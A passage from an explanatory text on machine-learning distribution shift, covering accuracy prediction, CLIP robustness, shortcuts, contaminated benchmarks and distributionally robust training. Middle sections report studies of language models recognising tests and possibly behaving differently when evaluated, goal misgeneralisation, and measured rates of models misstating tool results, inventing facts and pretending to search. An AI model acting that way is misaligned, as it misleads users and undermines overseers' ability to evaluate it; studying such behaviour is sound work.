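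The confidence threshold also badly underestimates the error after the shortcut in the two-feature example reverses. The model has low confidence when the features disagree, which happens in 18.5% of source cases. To match the source error of 5%, the method must count 27% of these disagreements as errors. After the reversal, the features disagree in 81.5% of cases, so the method estimates an error of 22%, while the true error is 95%.

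### When the estimates fail

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods of this kind on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual performance of the models, and called a method effective if it exceeded 0.7. The confidence threshold passed on 19 of the 29 datasets. This selection shows the range:

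| Target data | Rank correlation, confidence threshold | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.96 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.95 | 9 |
| Wildlife cameras, new places | 0.67 | 0 |
| Faces, blond men | 0.39 | 0 |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 0.30 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | 1 |

The methods worked best on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies had used most. They did worst on the three datasets in which a shortcut fails for a particular subgroup. In the face dataset, most blond people in the training data are women and most men have dark hair. Models therefore classify blond men as "not blond" with high confidence, and a method that relies on confidence counts these errors as correct.

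Yu and colleagues checked whether small subgroups are simply hard to predict. They split another dataset by type of object, which creates subgroups without a strong shortcut. The average rank correlation over five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 on this dataset, so the shortcuts seem to be the main cause of the failures. A large change in the inputs was not always a problem. Nine methods were effective on photographs with very different backgrounds, perhaps because the relationship between image and label had changed little.

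Source accuracy also failed to predict target accuracy on the tissue samples. Two other methods worked there, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.80, but one of them had a correlation of −0.96 on a different dataset. Without labels, a developer would not have known which method to trust. Rank correlations also measure only how well a method orders the models, so a method could put every model in the right order and still underestimate each one's error by 20 points.

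### Before any target data exist

Before an unknown shift, a developer can't count low-confidence target cases or fit a line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, and has only past shifts to go on. These give some reason to prefer a model with a clearly higher source score, if the candidates were trained in similar ways and nobody has found a shortcut or many wrong labels in the training data.

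Researchers study the shifts they can collect or simulate, and some argue that the standard benchmarks leave out the harmful ones. The datasets studied are therefore not a random sample of future shifts. We can't use the share of them that show a tight linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data as the probability that the next shift will show one.

A model's level of accuracy on new data is even harder to predict. Tissue models with the same source accuracy have lost anywhere from 0 to 45 points. A hospital preparing for an epidemic could reasonably use source scores to discard a model that scores ten points below the others, but not to estimate how many misdiagnoses to plan for.

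## Does training on very broad data remove the problem?

Most of the models in these tests were trained on a single dataset, such as ImageNet or the X-rays of a few hospitals. Developers now train general-purpose models on hundreds of millions of images and much of the text on the web. Inputs should rarely fall outside the range of such broad training data, which would already cover many changes that would be a shift for a model trained on a single dataset.

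### What breadth can guarantee

Part of this hope has a simple proof. Suppose the target distribution $Q$ makes up a share $w$ of the training distribution, so that $P = wQ + (1-w)P'$, where $P'$ covers everything else. Because losses are never negative,

$$R_P(f) = w\,R_Q(f) + (1-w)\,R_{P'}(f) \;\ge\; w\,R_Q(f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_Q(f)\le \frac{R_P(f)}{w}$$

If children make up a fifth of the source patients and a model is wrong about 2% of all source patients, it is wrong about at most 10% of the children. The same limit holds for any group that makes up at least a fifth of the source, so nobody has to know in advance which group will become the target.

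But if only one source patient in 1,000 is a child, the limit is a useless 2,000%. Web data cover a huge number of situations, but most make up a tiny share of the data, so the proof gives a useful limit for few of them. A model may still do well in rare situations because they resemble common ones, but only experiments can show whether it does. And data collected before a new disease appears contain no patients who have it, however broad the data are.

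### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on the original data are usually also more accurate after the data shift, so researchers need a way to distinguish robustness from accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data but loses 14 points instead of 5.

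They therefore compare each model's accuracy on the new data with the accuracy we would expect from its source score. They fit a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models and define effective robustness as the distance above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet-V2 predicts about 63% accuracy on the new images for a model that gets 75% on the original ones. If the model gets 69% on the new images, its effective robustness is 6 points, the amount by which it beats the prediction.

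A technique can have positive effective robustness and still not be worth using. Models trained to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But among models with the ResNet-50 design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. Training on more diverse data was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts (those between unmodified images), and the gains were small. On new image collections, the clearest gains among accurate models were between 1.1 and 2.1 points. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million Google images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

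### Where CLIP's robustness came from

Much larger gains came with CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. Training adjusts an image network and a text network so that each image matches its own text better than it matches other texts. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

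CLIP models lost about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, where most ImageNet models lost 12. Across a set of natural shifts, CLIP narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%. The comparison favors CLIP in one way, because only the ordinary models were trained on ImageNet. For zero-shot CLIP, both test sets differ from the training data, so a small gap between them is not evidence that a held-out score from that training data would predict CLIP's accuracy on either.

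In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of the gains: the number of images, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of text descriptions at test time, and the loss function that matches images to texts. To isolate the effect of text in training, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on these images and captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both models fell roughly on the line for earlier ImageNet models, so the captions had added almost no robustness.

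Miller and colleagues, among others, had already ruled out the number of images as the cause, since training on more images moves models along the line but not off it. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of images explained almost all of the gain. Their best model trained with captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so this experiment is weaker evidence about highly accurate models. But *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found the same pattern in a wider comparison, where CLIP models trained on any of six broad collections were robust to ImageNet shifts and those trained on the captioned ImageNet images were not.

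*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained on differently filtered image collections. The models' effective robustness on sketches and artistic renditions depended on which collection they had trained on, but it barely changed on natural photographs, which the filter did not affect. CLIP's success with sketches therefore seems to come largely from having trained on similar pictures. Its broad training data already included sketches, so they were no longer a change from that data. This kind of coverage helps whenever a future change resembles something already on the web.

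Developers can also lose some of this benefit when they adapt a broad model to their own task. Fang and colleagues cite experiments in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during this extra training. A hospital that retrains a general-purpose image model on its own scans may gain accuracy on those scans but make the model less robust to a change of scanner.

### Are newer models still caught out?

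If broad training works by making shifts familiar, old tests of robustness will overstate how well new models handle unfamiliar inputs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this has happened to ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs. Web images already include plenty of blur and compression, so a model trained on them may score well only because it has seen similar damage. LAION-C uses six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data, and they remained difficult for models including Gemini and GPT-4o.

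Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have similar problems. In *OODBench* (2026), every model did significantly worse on the hard out-of-distribution questions than on familiar ones. Several scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and one scored only 34.6%. The paper argues that making models larger won't be enough to remove this difficulty. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and newer models on natural images that tend to mislead models. Versions of CLIP designed to be more robust were sometimes even more vulnerable to these images.

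These benchmarks use difficult images on purpose. They are good evidence that unfamiliar inputs still exist for models trained on web data, but they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter such inputs.

### Shortcuts survive broad training

Breadth might also be expected to weaken shortcuts, since a feature that misleads in one part of the data may be uninformative in another. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts that had survived. They began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which GPT-4o answered 11,225 wrongly, and narrowed these down as follows:

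1. GPT-4o picked out errors that a misleading feature might explain, and people checked its choices. This left 194 questions.
2. For each question, an image generator produced ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
3. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 questions.

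One example is a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine. The umbrella may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original 124 questions, on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. This selection gives their accuracy:

| Model | Original shortcut questions | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
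|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o scored low because the selection started from its mistakes, but o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were not used to choose the questions. Their low scores suggest that different models share many of the same shortcuts.

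The size of the effect is less certain. The ordinary questions are a separate set, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty or from flaws in the generated pictures. With only ten pictures in each group, a model that is right half the time regardless of the feature has a 13% chance of showing a 30-point gap by luck. If three such models erred independently, at least one would show such a gap about a third of the time, so some of the 124 shortcuts may not be real. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

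The 124 questions are 0.2% of the original collection, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose 0.2 percentage points from its overall score. The true share of shortcut errors is probably higher, because a question had to pass every filter to be included, but an average score would still barely reflect them.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, on generated pictures with misleading features raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions whose shortcuts were absent from that training. This is encouraging, although each test used only about 25 questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. At these rates, the extra training raises overall accuracy only if shortcut questions make up more than about 24% of the questions the model faces. Perhaps the model learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which lowers accuracy when that answer is usually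 right.

### A failure of ability or of aim

After a shift in the data, a model can misread a picture, mistaking a sunny day for a rainy one, but it can also keep its skills and use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the second failure with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a computer-controlled character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin.

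During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The system acts as though it had learned an aim that matched the intended one in training but leads to different behaviour when the data change.

The game generated varied levels at random, but every training level rewarded "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally. Testing on held-out levels of the same kind therefore could not show which goal the system had learned. This is another case of underspecification, here of the system's goal. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of training levels, the character ignored it less often. Adding thousands more levels with the coin at the end could not have helped in this way, because they would still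 have rewarded both goals equally.

Because of this distinction, a developer should expect better models to reduce only some of these errors. Better image recognition should reduce errors like the one with the umbrella, but better jumping would only take the CoinRun character to the wrong place more reliably.

### When the test was in the training data

Broad training also makes it harder to find a fair test. The guarantee for a held-out test set requires that its cases play no part in building the model, and this is hard to check when the model was trained on much of the web. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test and can solve 60% of the remaining problems, it scores 68% on the test but would score only about 60% on similar new problems.

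SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, consists of 500 real problems from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the task that it should not have known.

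GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a particular name that the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning included information from the release notes that introduced the setting. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could account for a large part of that rise, although the audit doesn't establish how much.

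The audit also found errors in the other direction. Of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently, 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had serious flaws, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

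### When a model can tell a test from real use

A new, secret test rules out memorised answers, but a model may still detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, its score may not reflect its behaviour in ordinary use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from any company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on how well the models would detect tests unprompted, because asking the question prompts them to consider that they may be seeing a test.

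OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in their own data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore at least 0.935. If a harmful behaviour occurred in 1% of tests, the bound based on that distance could not rule out a rate of 94.5% in real use.

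Most of this distance may be harmless, since an exam question looks different from a casual request even if the model treats both the same way. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a model's internal signals that it is being tested also changed its safety-relevant behaviour, so developers can't assume that recognising a test has no effect.

Some developers monitor how often a model writes that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the language model Beam did so about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. The exception was a test of attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. This is some evidence that the tests were realistic, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in only 1.2% to 26.8% of records from tests of its alignment, though it could classify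 nearly all of them correctly when asked.

### Predicting behaviour from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid artificial tests by replaying real conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to count how often the replies contain each kind of bad behaviour.
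4. After release, count the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model and compare.

GPT-5.2 classified these replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to its rate for real use than to its rate for conventional tests. The replies therefore come from something close to the target distribution, so the developer can measure the error on that distribution almost directly.

The researchers predicted the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. They fixed the final predictions after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. This selection gives rates per 100,000 replies:

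| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

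The replay made some very accurate predictions, including that misstatements about tools would triple. It also predicted that invented facts would become half as common, but they became more common. Its worst error was on pretended searches, which were 21 times as frequent as predicted.

Across three releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in prohibited content. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were right for 7. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better mainly on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. Developers most need to know about these behaviours, but nobody can identify them with certainty before release.

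Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real system, such as how tools worked, and changes in what users asked for mattered less. Predictions based on replaying public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. Ordinary changes in users' requests over two or three years made the predictions worse but not useless.

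OpenAI has begun to use replay in its safety reviews before release. The method is much less suited to detecting rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it even once. Williams and colleagues also warn that a new tool or a major world event could make past conversations a poor guide to future ones.

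## Does training for the worst case help?

Broader data and replayed conversations help when the future resembles something already on record. A developer can also keep the same data and change the goal of training. ERM looks for the lowest average loss on the source sample. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks for the model whose worst risk is lowest over a set of distributions that the developer has chosen in advance:

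$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ R_Q(f)$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is the ambiguity set, and $R_Q(f)$ is the model's risk if $Q$ is the target. If the target is in $\mathcal U$, the model's risk on the target cannot exceed its worst risk over the set, but DRO gives no guarantee for targets outside it.

DRO is the same as ERM if the set of distributions contains only the source distribution. A set that contains every distribution is useless, because almost any model is always wrong on some distribution, so nearly all models look equally bad. The developer has to choose a set between these extremes, and that choice determines which shifts the model can withstand.

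### Making some cases more common

One simple ambiguity set contains every distribution in which no case is more than $\rho$ times as likely as in the source. Suppose $\rho = 20$ and a model is wrong about 1% of source cases. The worst distribution in the set makes each of those cases 20 times as likely, so the model's error rises to 20%. In general, a model with source error $R_P(f)$ has a worst error of

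$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U} R_Q(f) = \min\big(\rho\,R_P(f),\,1\big)$$

For other losses, the worst risk is the average loss over the worst $1/\rho$ of source cases, here the worst 5%.

This set covers any change in the mix of patients that stays within the limit. It also covers some concept shifts, because the weights apply to inputs and answers together. For example, patients whose records suggest one diagnosis but who have another can become more common. But weights only change how common existing cases are, so they cannot add cases that the source lacks. If the source contains no children, neither does any distribution in the set, and the guarantee of 20% does not apply to a hospital that treats them.

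### Moving cases

Reweighting also cannot make every X-ray slightly darker. An ambiguity set based on the Wasserstein distance allows this kind of change. The distance is the smallest average distance over which cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$d_W(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are cases from $P$ and $Q$, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing them. A Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ contains every distribution within distance $r$ of the source. With a radius of 0.5, every case can move by half a unit, or 5% of cases can move by 10 units while the rest don't move. The ball can therefore include distributions with inputs outside the source support. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit that a case moves, no distribution in the ball raises the risk by more than $Lr$.

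A ball works well for a new scanner that alters every image slightly, but poorly for a change in the patient mix. Suppose the records of older and younger patients are 30 units apart, and the share of older patients rises from 10% to 50%. Covering that change means moving 40% of the patients by 30 units, which requires a radius of 0.4 × 30 = 12. A ball that large also allows every patient's record to change by 12 units, which may be unrealistic. The developer must also choose the units, such as how many years of age count as much as ten points of blood pressure.

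### Changing the sizes of known groups

If a developer knows which groups of cases may become more common, the ambiguity set can contain just the mixtures of those groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this approach, called Group DRO, in large neural networks. The risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it never exceeds the risk of the worst group. Group DRO therefore looks for the model with the lowest error on its worst group:

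$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{g}\ R_{P_g}(f)$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of cases in group $g$. The diagnostic model that errs on 2% of younger patients and 20% of older ones has a worst risk of 20%, whatever the hospital's age mix. This limit fails if something changes within a group, for example if older patients arrive with a new disease.

The training algorithm keeps a weight $w_g$ for every group and repeats these steps:

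1. Pick a group at random and a training case $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\,\ell(f(x),y)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the case, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Groups on which the model keeps doing badly count for more in training. With four groups of equal weight and a step size of 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight from 0.25 to 0.289, while a loss of 0.1 raises it only to 0.252. Sagawa and colleagues found that a pass through the data took less than 5% longer with this method than in ordinary training.

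### Should an unknown shift have a probability?

DRO ignores how likely each distribution in the set is. To see what this can cost, suppose a hospital has to choose between two models before it knows whether next year will be ordinary (condition A) or bring an epidemic (condition B):

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Largest error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 2% | 40% | 40% | 28 points |
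| Steady | 10% | 12% | 12% | 8 points |

Regret is the difference between a model's error and that of the best available model under the same conditions. The steady model's largest error and largest regret are both smaller than the specialised model's. But if the probability of an epidemic is $p$, the expected errors are $2 + 38p$ percent for the specialised model and $10 + 2p$ percent for the steady one. The specialised model is better on average when $p$ is below $8/36$, or about 22%.

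Bayesians think the hospital should use a probability even if nobody can measure it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that people whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency act as if they assign a probability to every event. If the hospital cares only about the error rate and chooses the steady model, it acts as if an epidemic is at least 22% likely. If it treats the chance as 1% when it budgets for beds, the two decisions conflict. At 1%, the steady model's expected error is 10.0%, compared with 2.4% for the specialised one.

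A result in Sagawa and colleagues' paper gives Bayesians some support. When the loss is convex in the model's parameters and the sets of models and distributions are well behaved, the robust model also minimises expected loss under one distribution in the ambiguity set. Worst-case training is then equivalent to ordinary training on a pessimistic mix of data that was not chosen for its plausibility.

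The result can fail for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Suppose one model has errors of 2% in A and 40% in B, another has errors of 40% and 2%, and a compromise model has 25% in both. The compromise has the lowest worst error, but no probability makes it the best choice, because one of the other models always has an expected error of 21% or less. (Tossing a coin between those two for each patient would give 21% in both conditions, so even a cautious hospital has a better option than the compromise.)

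Critics of the Bayesian position reply that there may be too little evidence to support any single probability. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule, which uses a set of probabilities instead. The hospital calculates each option's expected result under every probability in the set and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best. If experts put the chance of an epidemic between 5% and 15%, the worst expected error is 7.7% for the specialised model and 10.3% for the steady model, so the hospital chooses the specialised model. If the range is 5% to 30%, the figures are 13.4% and 10.6%, so it chooses the steady model.

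Distributionally robust optimization has the same form as the maxmin rule, with an ambiguity set in place of the set of probabilities. The maxmin rule makes the same choice as a Bayesian when the set contains a single probability, and the same choice as the pure worst-case rule when it contains every probability from 0 to 1. It also requires judgement, because somebody has to set the limits of the range.

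Looking only at the largest error can also lead to odd choices. If the specialised model's error in an epidemic were 12.1% instead of 40%, the worst case would still favour the steady model for the sake of 0.1 points, even though it makes five times as many errors in an ordinary year. Regret avoids this, because it takes account of what the hospital gives up in each condition. In Varshney and Alemzadeh's paper, regret is the machine-learning counterpart of an engineer's safety reserve. They give it as a difference, like a safety margin, or as a ratio, like a safety factor:

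$$\max_\theta\big[R(f,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\theta\frac{R(f,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown conditions and $R^*(\theta)$ is the risk of the best model for those conditions.

With the original numbers, the difference and the ratio favour different models. The steady model's error is up to 5 times the lowest available (10% against 2%), while the specialised model's is at most 3.3 times (40% against 12%), so the ratio favours the specialised model. Adding a model nobody would use can also change the answer. If the hospital adds a candidate with errors of 90% in A and 1% in B, the largest ratio rises to 40 for the specialised model and 12 for the steady model, so the ratio now favours the steady model.

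The hospital can often avoid this dispute by asking only whether the chance of an epidemic exceeds 22%. If every expert puts the chance below 10%, the Bayesian and maxmin rules both lead to the specialised model. They can disagree only when the plausible range includes 22%. When the shift is completely unknown, however, the hospital cannot list the possible conditions or each model's error in them, so it cannot apply any of these rules.

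### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Even a developer who accepts worst-case reasoning may gain nothing from training for the worst case. With the limit of 20 on reweighting, a model with 1% source error has a worst-case error of 20%, and one with 2% has a worst-case error of 40%. Multiplying every error by 20 does not change which model has the lowest error, so DRO yields the same model as ERM.

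Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that under the 0–1 loss, the model with the lower source error always has the lower worst error, until the worst error reaches 100% and can no longer be used to compare models. The proof covers a broad family of sets, those that limit the f-divergence, an average measure of the reweighting.

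The example with a stable feature and a shortcut shows how this defeats the purpose. The shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of source cases, and the developer fears that this might drop to 5%. Cases in which the shortcut is wrong would then be 19 times as common, so the developer must allow weights up to 19 to include this shift in the set. The model that follows the shortcut then has a worst-case error of 95%. But the set also contains a distribution made up only of cases in which the stable feature is wrong, so the model that follows the stable feature has a worst-case error of 100%, and DRO selects the model that follows the shortcut.

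Developers usually train with smooth surrogate losses instead of the 0–1 loss, and the result is weaker for these. Hu and colleagues proved that, for models that output a single score, any solution of robust training is also a possible solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. With the usual classification losses, the target is generally still the best classifier for the source distribution. If the class of models is limited, robust training may give a different classifier from ERM, but nothing guarantees that the difference will help after a shift. The steeper loss also makes training more sensitive to outliers, including mislabelled cases.

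Hu and colleagues blame the loss functions used in classification and an ambiguity set that is too unrestricted. Robust training can make a real difference when the model predicts a number and the developer uses the same loss in training and testing. For classification, they recommend restricting the set with assumptions about the structure of the shift.

### How cautious should the model be?

Predicting how long patients stay in hospital shows both the benefit and the price of robust training. Suppose 90% of patients stay 2 days, 10% stay 12 days, and the model has no information to tell them apart, so it must give everyone the same prediction. Under the squared error, ERM predicts the average, 3 days. If long stays may become up to twice as common, DRO predicts 4 days, and if they may become up to five times as common, it predicts 7:

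| Training | Prediction | Risk in the source | Worst risk, up to 2 times | Worst risk, up to 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3 days | 9 | 17 | 41 |
| DRO, limit of 2 | 4 days | 10 | 16 | 34 |
| DRO, limit of 5 | 7 days | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The most cautious model has the same risk however the mix changes, but only because its prediction is five days off for every patient. If the mix does not change, its risk is almost three times that of ERM. A very large ambiguity set can make a model overly cautious in this way, because training concentrates on distributions that will probably never occur.

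Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analysed the same trade-off for Wasserstein balls. They derived upper limits on how much worse a decision based on source data does in the target than the best possible decision there. Leaving aside sampling error and a term that both methods share, the limits are

$$\text{ERM: } L\,d \qquad\qquad \text{DRO: } L\max(d-r,\,0)+\Lambda_r$$

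where $d$ is the true Wasserstein distance between source and target, $r$ is the radius and $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of distance. The price of caution, $\Lambda_r$, is the most that a shift within the ball can add to the expected loss of the best source decision.

Suppose $L$ is 1, the target is 2 units away and $\Lambda_r$ grows by 0.6 for each unit of radius. The limit for ERM is 2. The limit for DRO is 1.2 with a radius of 2, but 3 with a radius of 5, which is higher than the limit for ERM. DRO has the lower limit only if $\Lambda_r$ is less than $L$ times the smaller of the radius and the true distance. These are limits, so a method with a higher one may still do better in practice.

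In an example from the same paper, DRO gives the same result as ERM. The developer chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $|1-xz|$, where $z$ is always 1 in the source. ERM gives $x=1$, and so does DRO with any radius below 1. A related method, robust satisficing, allows a set amount of extra source loss and makes the loss grow as slowly as possible with the size of the shift. With an allowed extra loss of 0.6, it gives $x=0.4$. When $z$ changes to 3, its loss is 0.2 and ERM's is 2. But if $z$ stays at 1, its loss is 0.6 and ERM's is 0.

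Li and colleagues also simulated businesses that must order stock before they know the demand. With two products and a shift of known size in a random direction, DRO tended to beat ERM as the shift grew, though not in every direction. With ten stores and rising demand, DRO and robust satisficing generally led to lower costs than ERM when the developer had underestimated the rise. When the developer had overestimated it and early orders were cheap, businesses using DRO bought far too much stock and had substantially higher costs than those using ERM.

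In these simulations, Li and colleagues always gave the methods either the size or the direction of the shift, because source data alone offer no principled way to choose the radius. Supporters of DRO can reply that engineers also choose the thickness of a boiler's walls without knowing the highest pressure it will meet. That is a fair defence of a modest safety margin that has little downside, but the actual shift could still exceed the chosen radius.

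### Waterbirds and other known shortcuts

A developer who knows which feature may mislead the model can use a much narrower set of distributions. In the two-feature example, the label and the shortcut define four groups. The stable feature is right in 85% of cases in each group, so a model that follows it has a worst-group error of 15%. A model that follows the shortcut is wrong about every case in two of the groups. Group DRO therefore chooses the stable feature. This works because the developer assumes that the shortcut may change and the stable feature will not. The same assumption connects worst-case training with causal models.

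Sagawa and colleagues tested this idea with the Waterbirds dataset, which they built by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and it can use the background as a shortcut. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) lists the training images by group: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. About 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background.

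At first, Group DRO helped less than its objective suggests. A large network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land, and once its training loss is close to zero in every group, worst-case training has little left to improve. Under standard settings, accuracy on the worst group of bird test images was 60.0% with ERM and 76.9% with Group DRO. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both methods.

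Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from memorising their training data, either by stopping early or by penalising large weights much more than usual. With the stronger penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6% for Group DRO but fell to 21.3% for ERM, because ERM could no longer memorise the small group and fitted the larger ones instead. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This gives small groups more weight, since the gap between training and test error tends to be larger for them. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

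A fairer comparison lets each method use its own best settings. Sagawa and colleagues also included a simpler remedy, which trains on each group equally often. The third task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and its shortcut is the presence of words such as "never":

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, Group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, Group DRO |
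|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of the gain from Group DRO, so knowing the groups seems to have mattered more there than the worst-case objective. But on the sentence pairs, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, while Group DRO gained 11 points.

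Whether group DRO's lower average accuracy is worth accepting depends on the target data. If the target is the Waterbirds source mix plus an extra share of the group on which ERM does worst, group DRO makes fewer errors overall once that extra share exceeds about 11%. Below that, ERM may still be the better choice.

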